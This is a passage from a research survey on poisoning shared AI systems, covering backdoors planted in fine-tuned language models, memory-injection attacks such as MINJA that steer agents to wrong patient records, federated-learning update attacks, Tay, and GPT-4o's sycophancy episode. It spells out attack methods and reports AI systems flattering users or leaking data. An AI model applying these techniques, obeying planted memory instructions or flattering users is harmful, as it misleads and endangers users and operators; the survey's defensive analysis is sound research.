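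This was a severe test because the models read only competing statements about those facts, but it helps explain the apparent disagreement. An attacker seems to need enough examples for the model to learn the behaviour, and then has to outweigh only the honest examples about the same question. A false claim about a newly founded company might meet almost no contrary data, while one about the capital of France would meet a great deal.

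Churina and colleagues found that a model's preference on an individual question often stayed the same for a long period, then switched rapidly to the false answer. An operator could test a checkpoint shortly before such a switch, find nothing wrong, and release a very different model soon afterwards.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where honest data helped the attacker, whereas in the results discussed so far it had at worst failed to help against the attack.

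In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 of these examples. This copy never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time but still answered everyone else in English.

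This experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. But the effect also appeared without subliminal learning. After training on 600 examples of outdated bird names given to Michael, the model adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its replies to him. Adding 20,000 examples of current bird names given to other users raised the rate to 71.9%. A small image classifier behaved similarly. After training on digits with a white patch and false labels, it gave the false label to 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds. The rate rose to 60.5% when Clarke and colleagues added correctly labelled digits without the patch.

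Clean examples help the attack by separating two cues that always appear together in the poisoned German data: the name Michael and a request for numbers. Without clean examples, the model associates the German trait mainly with the number task, which has no visible effect when a later user asks for a story. Once the training data includes many number requests from other users, none with the trait, the name is the better predictor, and it can appear in any conversation.

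Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model. With nₚ poisoned and n_c clean examples, the fraction of the trait that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. At the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 1,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 37%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones (q = 0), L stays at 3%. With only 50 poisoned examples, L stays near 3% even with 100,000 matching clean examples.

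The experiments broadly agreed with this account. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names, the German answers disappeared. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions also reduced the rate to zero. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. Adding clean data strengthened the backdoor until the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example, then began to weaken it. A user with 500 poisoned examples among millions would be past that point unless the operator used very large batches.

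The language models in these tests had four to eight billion parameters, and most runs trained a small adapter instead of the whole model. The results also depended on the training algorithm, and some runs on the whole model learned the German habit and then lost it. An ordinary user could include an unusual name in every prompt and rely on other customers for the contrasting examples, but nobody in these experiments was limited to voting, so whether votes alone would transfer enough of a trait is untested.

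The result undermines one way of screening feedback. An operator might train a test copy of the model on one customer's data and admit the data to the shared training set if the copy shows no harm. Clarke and colleagues' model would have passed that test when trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, then learned the backdoor once the operator mixed in other customers' data.

### Learning through a shared memory

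An operator can also let a language model learn from its users without changing the model's parameters. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a database. It can save a record of each finished task in a memory store, search the store for records that resemble a new request, and add them to its prompt as examples. If all users share the store, one user's records influence the answers that others receive. Restoring an older copy of the store would reverse any damage from harmful records, but restoring an older model checkpoint wouldn't.

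*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can plant a harmful record in an agent's memory by sending ordinary requests. An attacker might use the method, called MINJA, to make a medical agent return patient B's prescriptions when a clinician asks about patient A. The attacker first asks about A and adds a false reason for looking under B. The agent repeats that reason in its own reasoning, retrieves B's data and saves the record. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the added text. The agent finds the earlier records and copies their reasoning, so its memory eventually holds a normal-looking question about A with reasoning that leads to B. When the clinician asks about A, the agent retrieves that record and follows its reasoning.

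In this design, the agent uses the user's feedback to decide whether to save a record, so an attacker can approve their own malicious records. Dong and colleagues tested the attack on agents for online shopping, medical databases and general questions, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the planted records produced the harmful reasoning 76.8% of the time.

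Those rates are much higher than most of the open-ended results from voting. The attack is also faster, because a saved record can affect the next request, while a vote has no effect until the next checkpoint. However, a record is easier to trace to an account and delete than the influence of a vote. Both methods may be less effective at changing facts the model learned in training. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that injected facts, in contrast to injected preferences and personas, tend to correct themselves if they conflict with the model's training. Hillel and colleagues' votes similarly changed coding habits more readily than factual replies. MINJA's medical example avoids this obstacle because the model didn't learn the patient's prescription in training.

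MINJA's success rates may not hold in working services. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that real systems accumulate many legitimate records, retrieve varying numbers of them and serve a wider range of users. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* summarises the objection as "idealized conditions". MINJA also requires a shared memory store. If each user had a separate one, the attacker would have to take over the victim's account or otherwise pose as the victim.

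The volume of honest records is only partly reassuring, because retrieval depends on similarity. Suppose an agent retrieves the three records closest to each request. If the attacker has planted five about patient A and nobody else has asked about A, all three could be malicious, even in a store of a million records. If clinicians had asked about A every day for a year, the agent could retrieve their records instead. As with training data, honest records about unrelated subjects offer little protection.

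*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises another attack on memory, which enters through the agent's tools, because it has to store the same text hundreds of times. Simply removing duplicates would prevent this. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack that spreads its effect over several tasks, each of which leaves a record that looks harmless, so checking records one at a time would miss it. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned examples similarly look harmless until the model trains on them alongside clean ones.

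A shared memory can cause errors without any attacker. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. A later user who means the previous calendar year asks the same question and gets a count of two. The correct answer is zero, but the later user has no obvious reason to doubt the count.

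Yang and colleagues tested such conventions with GPT-4o in two shared systems. One agent answered questions about two collections of hospital records, and another worked in a shared Slack workspace, where it could see the earlier conversation. The conventions changed 59.6% of later runs on one hospital collection, 70.7% on the other, and 57.4% in Slack. The researchers chose conventions that could cause errors, matched them with related questions, and kept only questions that the agent could answer correctly without the shared record, so these figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

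They also had a language model remove personal conventions from each record before saving it. This reduced the rate to 6% in Slack, but only to 33% on the hospital collection that had started at 70.7%. The hospital agent saves program code as well as text, so a convention can remain in the code after the text explaining it is removed.

Separate stores would prevent this kind of interference and also help with confidentiality. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which an agent disclosed one person's information to another because it searched a common pool of memories. Dividing the pool by user prevented this, as did checking who owned each record before the agent used it. But the agent then learns nothing from other users.

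*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise called ShareMem, which shares reusable experience and keeps personal preferences separate. That would help with a preference such as rounding costs to the nearest dollar, if the agent recognises it as one person's choice. The patient count is harder, because "last year means the past 12 months" could be one clinician's habit or a rule for the whole hospital, and the saved record may not show which.

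## What changes when parties send model updates instead of data?

An operator can at least read the records in a shared memory or training set. In federated learning, the parties keep their data to themselves and send the operator only numbers calculated from it. Google uses this method to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

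Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current parameters θ to n of the N parties. Party k trains on its own data for a few passes, arrives at new parameters θₖ, and returns the difference uₖ = θₖ − θ. The server then averages these updates and applies the result:

θ′ = θ + η (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Here η is the server's step size. If the parties are phones, there may be billions, and only a small fraction take part in each round. If they are companies, there are usually at most a hundred, and all take part in every round.

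A party that writes its own update can send numbers that no dataset would produce. For example, the gradient of max(x, y) with respect to x is always 0 or 1, but the party can send 50 instead.

Plain averaging does not stop one party from controlling the average. Suppose ten parties train a model with one parameter and a learning rate of η = 1. Nine honest parties each send 0.1, and the attacker wants the average to be 1. It solves (9 × 0.1 + x) / 10 = 1 for x and sends 9.1. To get an average of −50, it would send −500.9.

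The attacker doesn't have to see the other updates to do this. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes a "counter-gradient" attack, in which the attacker calculates their total from the change in the model. If ten updates are averaged, the attacker sent 0.1 in the last round and the parameter rose by 0.1, then all ten updates added up to 1 and the other nine added up to 0.9. That total is an accurate estimate for the current round as long as honest updates change little from one round to the next.

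### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The median of the ten updates is 0.1 whether the attacker sends 9.1 or nine million. In a real model, the server takes the median separately for each parameter. This defense requires more than half of the parties to be honest, because an attacker who controls six of the ten can choose the middle values.

A trimmed mean discards the m highest and m lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With m = 1, it discards the 9.1 and one of the 0.1s, so the result is again 0.1. The operator has to choose m in advance, and with more than m attackers, some of their values can get into the average.

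Krum compares whole updates. It scores each one by adding up its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, where n is the number of parties and f is the number of attackers the operator expects. It keeps the update with the lowest score. With f = 1, an honest update in the example scores 0 and the attacker's scores 7 × 9² = 567. Krum's guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so with ten parties it covers at most three attackers. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

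Aggregation rules designed to resist malicious updates can make the model less accurate even when nobody attacks it. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared several of these rules with plain averaging on CIFAR-10, with the images divided unevenly among 1,000 simulated clients. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9% because it discards every update but one.

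### How attackers get past these rules

All of these rules treat unusual updates as suspect, but honest parties can send unusual updates too. Suppose a keyboard model has a parameter that matters only to speakers of a minority language. Two of nine phones send 1 for it and seven send 0. The average is 0.22, but the median is 0, so the model never learns what the two users need.

No aggregation rule can avoid this problem entirely. Suppose the server receives nine 0s and one 1. If the party that sent 1 is malicious, all the honest parties agree on 0, and the server should return 0. But if one of the parties that sent 0 is malicious, the honest average is 1/9. The server sees the same ten numbers in both cases, so it can't be right in both. Farhadkhani and colleagues give the general limit. With F attackers among N parties, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than

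F / (N − F) × the largest difference between two honest parties

With four attackers among ten, the error can be two-thirds of that difference. If at least half of the parties are malicious, no such guarantee is possible.

When the parties' data varies a lot, a plain average of their updates can be a better choice than a robust aggregation rule. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers attackers who can only put false labels on their data. It proves that with sufficiently varied data, the error of the plain average grows no faster than that of the best possible rule, and its experiments confirm that robust rules don't always do better. The result doesn't cover attackers who can send any update they choose.

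An attacker can also send updates within the range of the honest ones. Suppose nine honest updates are spread evenly from 0.06 to 0.14, so their median is 0.10. If the attacker sends 0.14, the median of all ten is 0.105. Over 1,000 rounds, the extra 0.005 adds up to 5 if nothing offsets it. In an attack called Little Is Enough, the attacker does this for every parameter at once by estimating the average and spread of the honest updates, then sending the average shifted by a small multiple of the spread.

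Honest parties' updates counteract changes that make the model worse on their own data. They don't counteract a backdoor in this way, because honest data hardly ever contain its trigger and it barely affects average accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a backdoor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues put in a next-word model, which worked more than 90% of the time under plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues also say that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although the same technique does not affect overall accuracy even in an unprotected system.

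Finally, the guarantees assume a limit on the share of malicious accounts, but one attacker can open many accounts. If ten honest parties share a model that takes the median of their updates, an attacker with 11 fake (Sybil) accounts controls the result.

### Achieving the same result with false data

Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, an attacker can achieve the same result by running the unmodified training software on false data as by sending freely chosen updates. They are responding to some researchers' view that freely chosen updates are an unrealistic threat because the attacker has to tamper with the software.

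Their proof concerns personalised federated learning, in which each party n has its own model θₙ and all parties share a global model ρ. In the simplest version, training minimises

Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + λ Σ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

The loss Lₙ measures how badly a party's model fits its data Dₙ. The second sum penalises personal models for being far from the global one, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The theorem says that an attacker can bring ρ to a chosen target with updates that settle down over time if and only if it can bring ρ as close as it likes to that target with false data. It relies on these conditions:

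- every party's loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys in which training could get stuck);
- the learning rate is constant;
- any party that supplies enough consistent data gets a personal model close to the one it wants, whatever the others do.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression satisfy the last condition, which they call local PAC* learning. This condition makes personalisation worthwhile for honest users, but it also lets an attacker reliably control its own personal model.

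To see the conversion in the ten-party example, suppose the honest parties have so much data that their personal models stay at 0.1. The squared penalty makes ρ the average of the ten personal models, so the attacker needs its own to be 9.1. The attacker invents questions, answers them as a model with parameter 9.1 would, and submits the results as its dataset. The unmodified software then learns 9.1 from that dataset and sends the harmful update.

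In linear regression, one invented data point is enough for the attack, but its values grow with the number of users and would look absurd in a large system. The attacker can avoid such extreme values by spreading the effect over many normal-sized points. In a test on MNIST, ten honest users had 6,000 labelled digits each. One attacker with 2,000 invented items made the global model label each digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. Those items contained pixel values that no real image could have. An attack using valid pixel values worked equally well but needed much more data.

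Farhadkhani and colleagues also tried replacing the squared penalty with the plain distance, which limits how strongly any one party can pull on ρ, and the counter-gradient attack then failed.

The theorem doesn't generally cover deep neural networks, because different sets of parameters can produce the same outputs, so a party has no single model to target. It can apply if the operator freezes every layer except the last. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tests whole networks experimentally. The attacker calculates a harmful gradient, then searches for an image whose gradient is as similar as possible. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so the match is imperfect. False data was therefore less effective overall than false gradients, but in some settings it still reduced the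 network's accuracy to that of random guessing when as little as 1% of the data was poisoned.

That attacker reads the model's current parameters and prepares new images at every training step. A phone that takes part in federated learning could do this whenever the server selects it, but someone who uploads a fixed dataset couldn't.

Updates also remain more dangerous than data in at least one respect. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. For convex losses, the harm from f attackers among n parties grows in proportion to f / (n − f) if they can only falsify data. If they can send any update and make up at least a third of the parties, it can grow as fast as √(f / (n − 2f)). With four attackers among ten parties, these expressions equal 0.67 and 1.41,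 ignoring constant factors. The proof relies on attackers who watch all the messages and change their behaviour during training, which they can't do through a fixed dataset. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues, which is about whether an attacker can reach a target model.

### The F-Secure experiments

*How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) tests poisoning on a simple security model at F-Secure, a Finnish cybersecurity company. The model learns which programs normally start which others. For example, Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and many programs start the Windows command prompt, but Word hardly ever starts the command prompt. When it does, someone has probably opened a malicious attachment.

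Each of 247 computers counted its program launches for 24 hours and sent a table of the counts to a server, which added the tables together. The total was about 22.5 million launches of 41,975 different pairs of programs. The model scored each pair by how often it occurred, given how common the two programs were individually. It sorted the pairs into anomaly categories, from 1 for normal to 90 for most suspicious.

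The attacker controlled one computer and wanted to make a suspicious pair look normal everywhere. Kirichenko and colleagues tried three methods:

- **Inflating the pair's count.** The attacker calculated how many launches would move the pair into category 1. Reporting exactly that number worked about half the time, because the other computers' counts had changed since the last update. Reporting 20% more always worked.
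- **Reporting negative counts for the two programs.** This made the programs look rarer individually, so the pair seemed less odd. It reached category 1 in 70% of cases, but a server can stop it by rejecting negative numbers.
- **Adding other rare pairs.** This shifted the boundaries between categories without changing the target's own count. With 9,047 false launches, one pair fell from category 50 to 30. With 345,466, another fell from 40 to 10.

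The smaller attacks were hard to notice because an average computer reported about 91,000 launches and one honest computer reported 5.6 million. Looking for outliers didn't work well because honest computers had completely different patterns from one another. Comparing a computer's reports with its earlier reports could expose large changes but not a few hundred extra launches.

*A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) reports a follow-up with 3,149 local tables. When one table contained an inflated count, the median kept all five target pairs in suspicious categories, as did a trimmed mean that discarded the highest 50% of counts. Discarding only the highest 10% didn't help. Both the median and the 50% trimmed mean failed for almost every pair against five attackers, and for all five pairs against ten.

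The median failed to stop five attackers, though they were only 0.16% of the 3,149 computers. The server ignored computers that had never reported the target pairs, and at most five honest computers had ever reported any of them. The attackers needed to outnumber only those few, so an honest majority overall does not protect a part of the model that hardly anyone uses.

The researchers had more success with a detector that learned what honest tables look like. It measured the share of suspicious pairs in each table and discarded abnormal tables before the server added up the rest. In the single-attacker tests, it caught all 1,000 poisoned tables. When the researchers divided an attack among as many as 50 computers, it missed at most one.

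The detector also did less damage to the model than the robust aggregation rules, which changed many pairs' categories even without an attack and sometimes made a highly suspicious pair look normal. The detector changed them by 0.14 of a category on average, on a scale that now ran from 1 to 10. In a three-month live trial, it rejected 20 to 80 of the more than 40,000 tables that arrived each day. Some of the rejected tables came from servers doing maintenance, and others from computers under penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses).

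These results are encouraging, but they come from different tests. The live trial used a much less sensitive setting than the attack experiments, so its low rejection rate and the near-perfect detection rate may not be achievable together. The experiments also reused the original attacks instead of ones designed to evade the new detector.

### Do real attackers control enough parties?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on federated learning greatly exaggerates the threat. Many published attacks assume that the attacker controls up to 25% of the parties, which would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for an attacker who can only falsify data. They put the limit at 0.01% for an attacker who can rewrite updates, because that attacker has to break into each device and keep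 control of it.

To control even 0.01% of a billion phones, an attacker would need 100,000 of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate $25 per phone, so the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep its software compatible with the app, and Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a team could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

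In their simulations, attacks at these levels reduced the accuracy of plain averaging as follows. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records:

| Dataset | No attack | False data from 0.1% of clients | False updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

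The paper's FEMNIST figures are inconsistent, since elsewhere it gives the losses as about 5 percentage points for false data and 2 for false updates. But its results for better aggregation rules are clear. With clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, realistic attacks cause a loss of at most one percentage point on any of the three datasets. Clipping also takes little computation. In the ten-party example, clipping each update to at most 0.2 would reduce the attacked average from 1 to 0.11.

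The claim that plain averaging is "highly robust" is much less convincing for a shared model that is continually updated. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that once the server selects a single attacker who rewrites updates, plain averaging can't learn anything further. The model survives for a while because attackers are rarely selected. FEMNIST training used 50 of 34,000 clients per round, so if 0.01% of clients were attackers, one would be selected about once in 200 rounds. But they say real systems may select up to 5,000 devices per round, and at the same 0.01%, about 39% of rounds would include an attacker. They also measure damage by the best accuracy in any round, so a model that collapses in round 200 is still scored on its accuracy before the collapse. That may be acceptable for a model trained once, but a continually updated model has to keep working after round 200.

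Their conclusions also apply only to untargeted attacks, which try to make the model less accurate for everyone, and not to backdoors. They assume that the operator has already blocked Sybil accounts. Farhadkhani and colleagues object to this threat model, noting that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. Their theorem shows that an attacker may not need to break into devices, but it doesn't show that a tiny share of parties is enough. The attacker in their MNIST test was one of only 11 users.

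More recent work hasn't settled the dispute. *XFED* (2026) notes that earlier papers proposed fake clients as a way to reach about 20% of participants without taking over real devices. It considers malware more realistic, so it studies compromised devices that each prepare their own harmful update without communicating with each other. It cites past malware campaigns as support, but these don't show that anyone has taken over a fifth of a federated system. Bouaziz and colleagues' figure of 1% is much lower, though still ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false data.

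The criticism is persuasive for a large consumer service that clips updates, checks for fake accounts and worries mainly about overall accuracy. It is weaker for attacks on one rare behaviour, as the F-Secure follow-up shows with its five computers. In a federation of 20 hospitals, one dishonest member is already 5% of the parties, and the multi-party theorem described earlier applies. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that such organisations have contracts and professionally maintained systems, so one is unlikely to attack the others or remain compromised for long. That is reasonable, but it means the protection comes from contracts and IT departments, not from the learning algorithm.

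### Private updates are hard to inspect

Companies often adopt federated learning to avoid collecting users' data, but an update can reveal the data it was computed from. Bouaziz and colleagues produce poisoned images with a technique that was originally a privacy attack, used to reconstruct someone's training images from the gradient they sent.

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. In a simple version, each pair of parties agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds all the updates.

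In the ten-party example, the server would learn only that the total is 10. It could calculate the average, but not the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, because those require the separate values. It couldn't tell whether one party sent 9.1 and the other nine sent 0.1 each, or all ten sent 1. F-Secure's detector would be useless too, because it has to examine each computer's table of the programs someone has been running. The counter-gradient attack would still work, because it needs only the attacker's own updates and the changes in the global model.

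An operator can balance privacy against resistance to attackers by averaging updates within groups. Suppose 1,000 parties form 20 groups of 50, and the server sees only each group's average and takes the median of those averages. Ten attackers in ten different groups can corrupt half of the averages. If the server saw every update and took the median of all 1,000, corrupting half would take 500 attackers. Larger groups provide more privacy but let fewer attackers corrupt half of the averages.

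Another option is to require each party to attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is below a size limit. This would block the update of size 9.1 without revealing anyone's update, but it would not stop a backdoor spread over many updates of ordinary size.

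## Has one party ever corrupted a deployed shared model?

Almost all the attacks described so far took place in laboratories or simulations. A real case would need a shared model that learns from its users, someone who deliberately fed it bad data, and other users who got worse results because of what it learned. There seems to be no public case with good evidence for all three. Microsoft's chatbot Tay comes closest, and spammers have certainly tried to corrupt shared models.

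### Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It imitated the casual speech of young people and learned from its conversations. A few hours later, a post on the message board 4chan linked to Tay's account and urged people to bombard it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Tay soon denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent game developer, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Fortune*. Microsoft suspended the experiment after more than 96,000 tweets.

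Much of this required no learning, because anyone could write "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever came next. Another report in the AI Incident Database found that many of the nastiest tweets were produced this way. A frozen chatbot with the same function would have posted them too. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would therefore not have stopped them, so these requests were adversarial inputs and not poisoning.

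The first report says Tay also picked up the trolls' language and used it unprompted in tweets that weren't copies, such as its reply to an innocent question about the comedian Ricky Gervais. If Tay learned that language from the trolls, they poisoned the model, and the effect reached an unrelated user. But a chatbot can also pick up offensive language from text it trained on before launch, and nobody outside Microsoft could compare Tay's parameters before and after the attack.

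Microsoft disclosed too little to settle whether the attackers used Tay's repeat function, its learning process or both. The company first attributed Tay's behaviour to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A statement quoted in DW's *A racist machine* attributed the behaviour to a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, then wrote that the attackers had "exploited a vulnerability", which could refer to either or both. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) notes that the company didn't disclose the exact flaw. Published accounts also disagree about where the repeat function came from. The report that mentions Gervais describes it as built in, while a third entry in the AI Incident Database says its origin is not publicly known.

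PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces a catalogue of AI attacks compiled by the American non-profit MITRE, lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of poisoning. According to its entry, attackers used the repeat function to fill Tay's training data with offensive language. This is plausible, since a bot that trains on its conversations may train on the lines it was told to repeat, but Microsoft did not confirm it. Later research such as *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* studies how easily users can make a chatbot toxic after release, but a laboratory study can't show what happened inside Tay.

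Tay returned on 30 March, after engineers had blocked racist and sexist remarks. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that Tay soon tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, and that Microsoft made the profile private. There is strong evidence that a coordinated crowd made Tay publish offensive text, but much weaker evidence that the crowd changed what Tay had learned. No single party acted alone.

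### Spammers and Gmail

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports that a message is or isn't spam. Bursztein (2018), writing as a security researcher at Google, says in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", trying to shift what the filter accepts. Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

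This is first-hand evidence from the operator, which could see the false reports in its own data. But Bursztein doesn't claim that any attempt succeeded, and he gives no figures for the accounts involved or any change in the filter. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks reputation, so a shift in one classifier might not have let spam through.

Bursztein also describes other abuse of feedback. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. Attackers could buy accounts and internet addresses on black-market forums, and he thinks operators' limits on each account helped create that market.

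### What a poisoned spam filter does in the laboratory

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested an attack that makes a spam filter block legitimate mail until users give up on the filter, whereas spammers wanted Gmail to accept their mail. Their paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, used SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation trains one copy on everybody's mail and retrains it regularly. The attacker only sends emails, which the organisation correctly labels as spam and trains on.

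SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain the word. Suppose there are 5,000 of each, and a word appears in 50 legitimate messages and no spam. If the attacker sends 101 messages containing the word, its score rises from 0 to 0.66. The same number of messages would raise the score of a word that appears in 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages only from 0.09 to 0.16. The attack works best on words with little honest data, as with the rarely used bus route, but an attacker can put a whole dictionary in every message and raise the scores of thousands of such words at once.

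Nelson and colleagues tried this with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Adding 101 attack messages to 10,000 ordinary ones made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker supplied only 1% of the messages, but they were extremely long. A set of 204 attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so a limit on message length would have made the attack much harder.

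A second attack was aimed at one particular email. A company competing for a contract might want to hide a rival's bid, so it sends spam containing the names and products it expects the bid to mention. When the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter's verdict changed for 60% of targets, though there were only 20. The attack used 300 messages against a filter trained on 5,000, which is 6% of the original number, although the paper gives it as 16%.

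Other researchers had found smaller effects with less effort. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 study at Dalhousie University that added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Neither study shows that anyone disabled a filter that an organisation was using this way.

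One real but incomplete case comes from malware detection. In 2020, the security company McAfee noticed an unusual surge in reports of one family of ransomware, according to PromptRiskDB. Someone had submitted many samples in a short time to VirusTotal, a service through which security companies share suspicious files. The samples had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. McAfee's researchers found that the sender had used a program to generate variants of one original file. Some variants wouldn't run but were still classified as the same ransomware. The submissions show that someone polluted a shared source of data, but they don't show who did it, why, or whether any detector got worse for its other users.

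### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

The best-documented change to a widely shared model involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains the model with several weighted reward signals, and that the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had criticised the first account as "relatively thin", compared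 the second to a good report on a service outage.

A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Once the weight on user approval passes one third, training pushes the model toward flattery, even though no user has changed their mind.

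OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones required for release measured flattery. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Those tests relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they partly measured the same approval that training had just rewarded. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

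The company watched early usage and user feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

There is little doubt that everyone's model changed and that the old version behaved better, but the role of the ratings is less certain. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account includes a test that separates the effects. Even if the ratings were the main cause, the episode shows only that the combined feedback of many users can shift a shared model, much as ordinary use caused the bad behavior in Cursor's assistant.

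### Companies that plant recommendations

Commercial motives for manipulating AI systems are easier to document. Microsoft (2026) described companies that hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, for instance for financial or health advice. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the click.

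Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools, advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory", made the buttons easy to add.

The researchers counted attempts but didn't measure how many succeeded. They say effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Microsoft's Copilot. Second-hand accounts can lose these distinctions. For example, an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) refers to over 50 companies and says that biased recommendations resulted.

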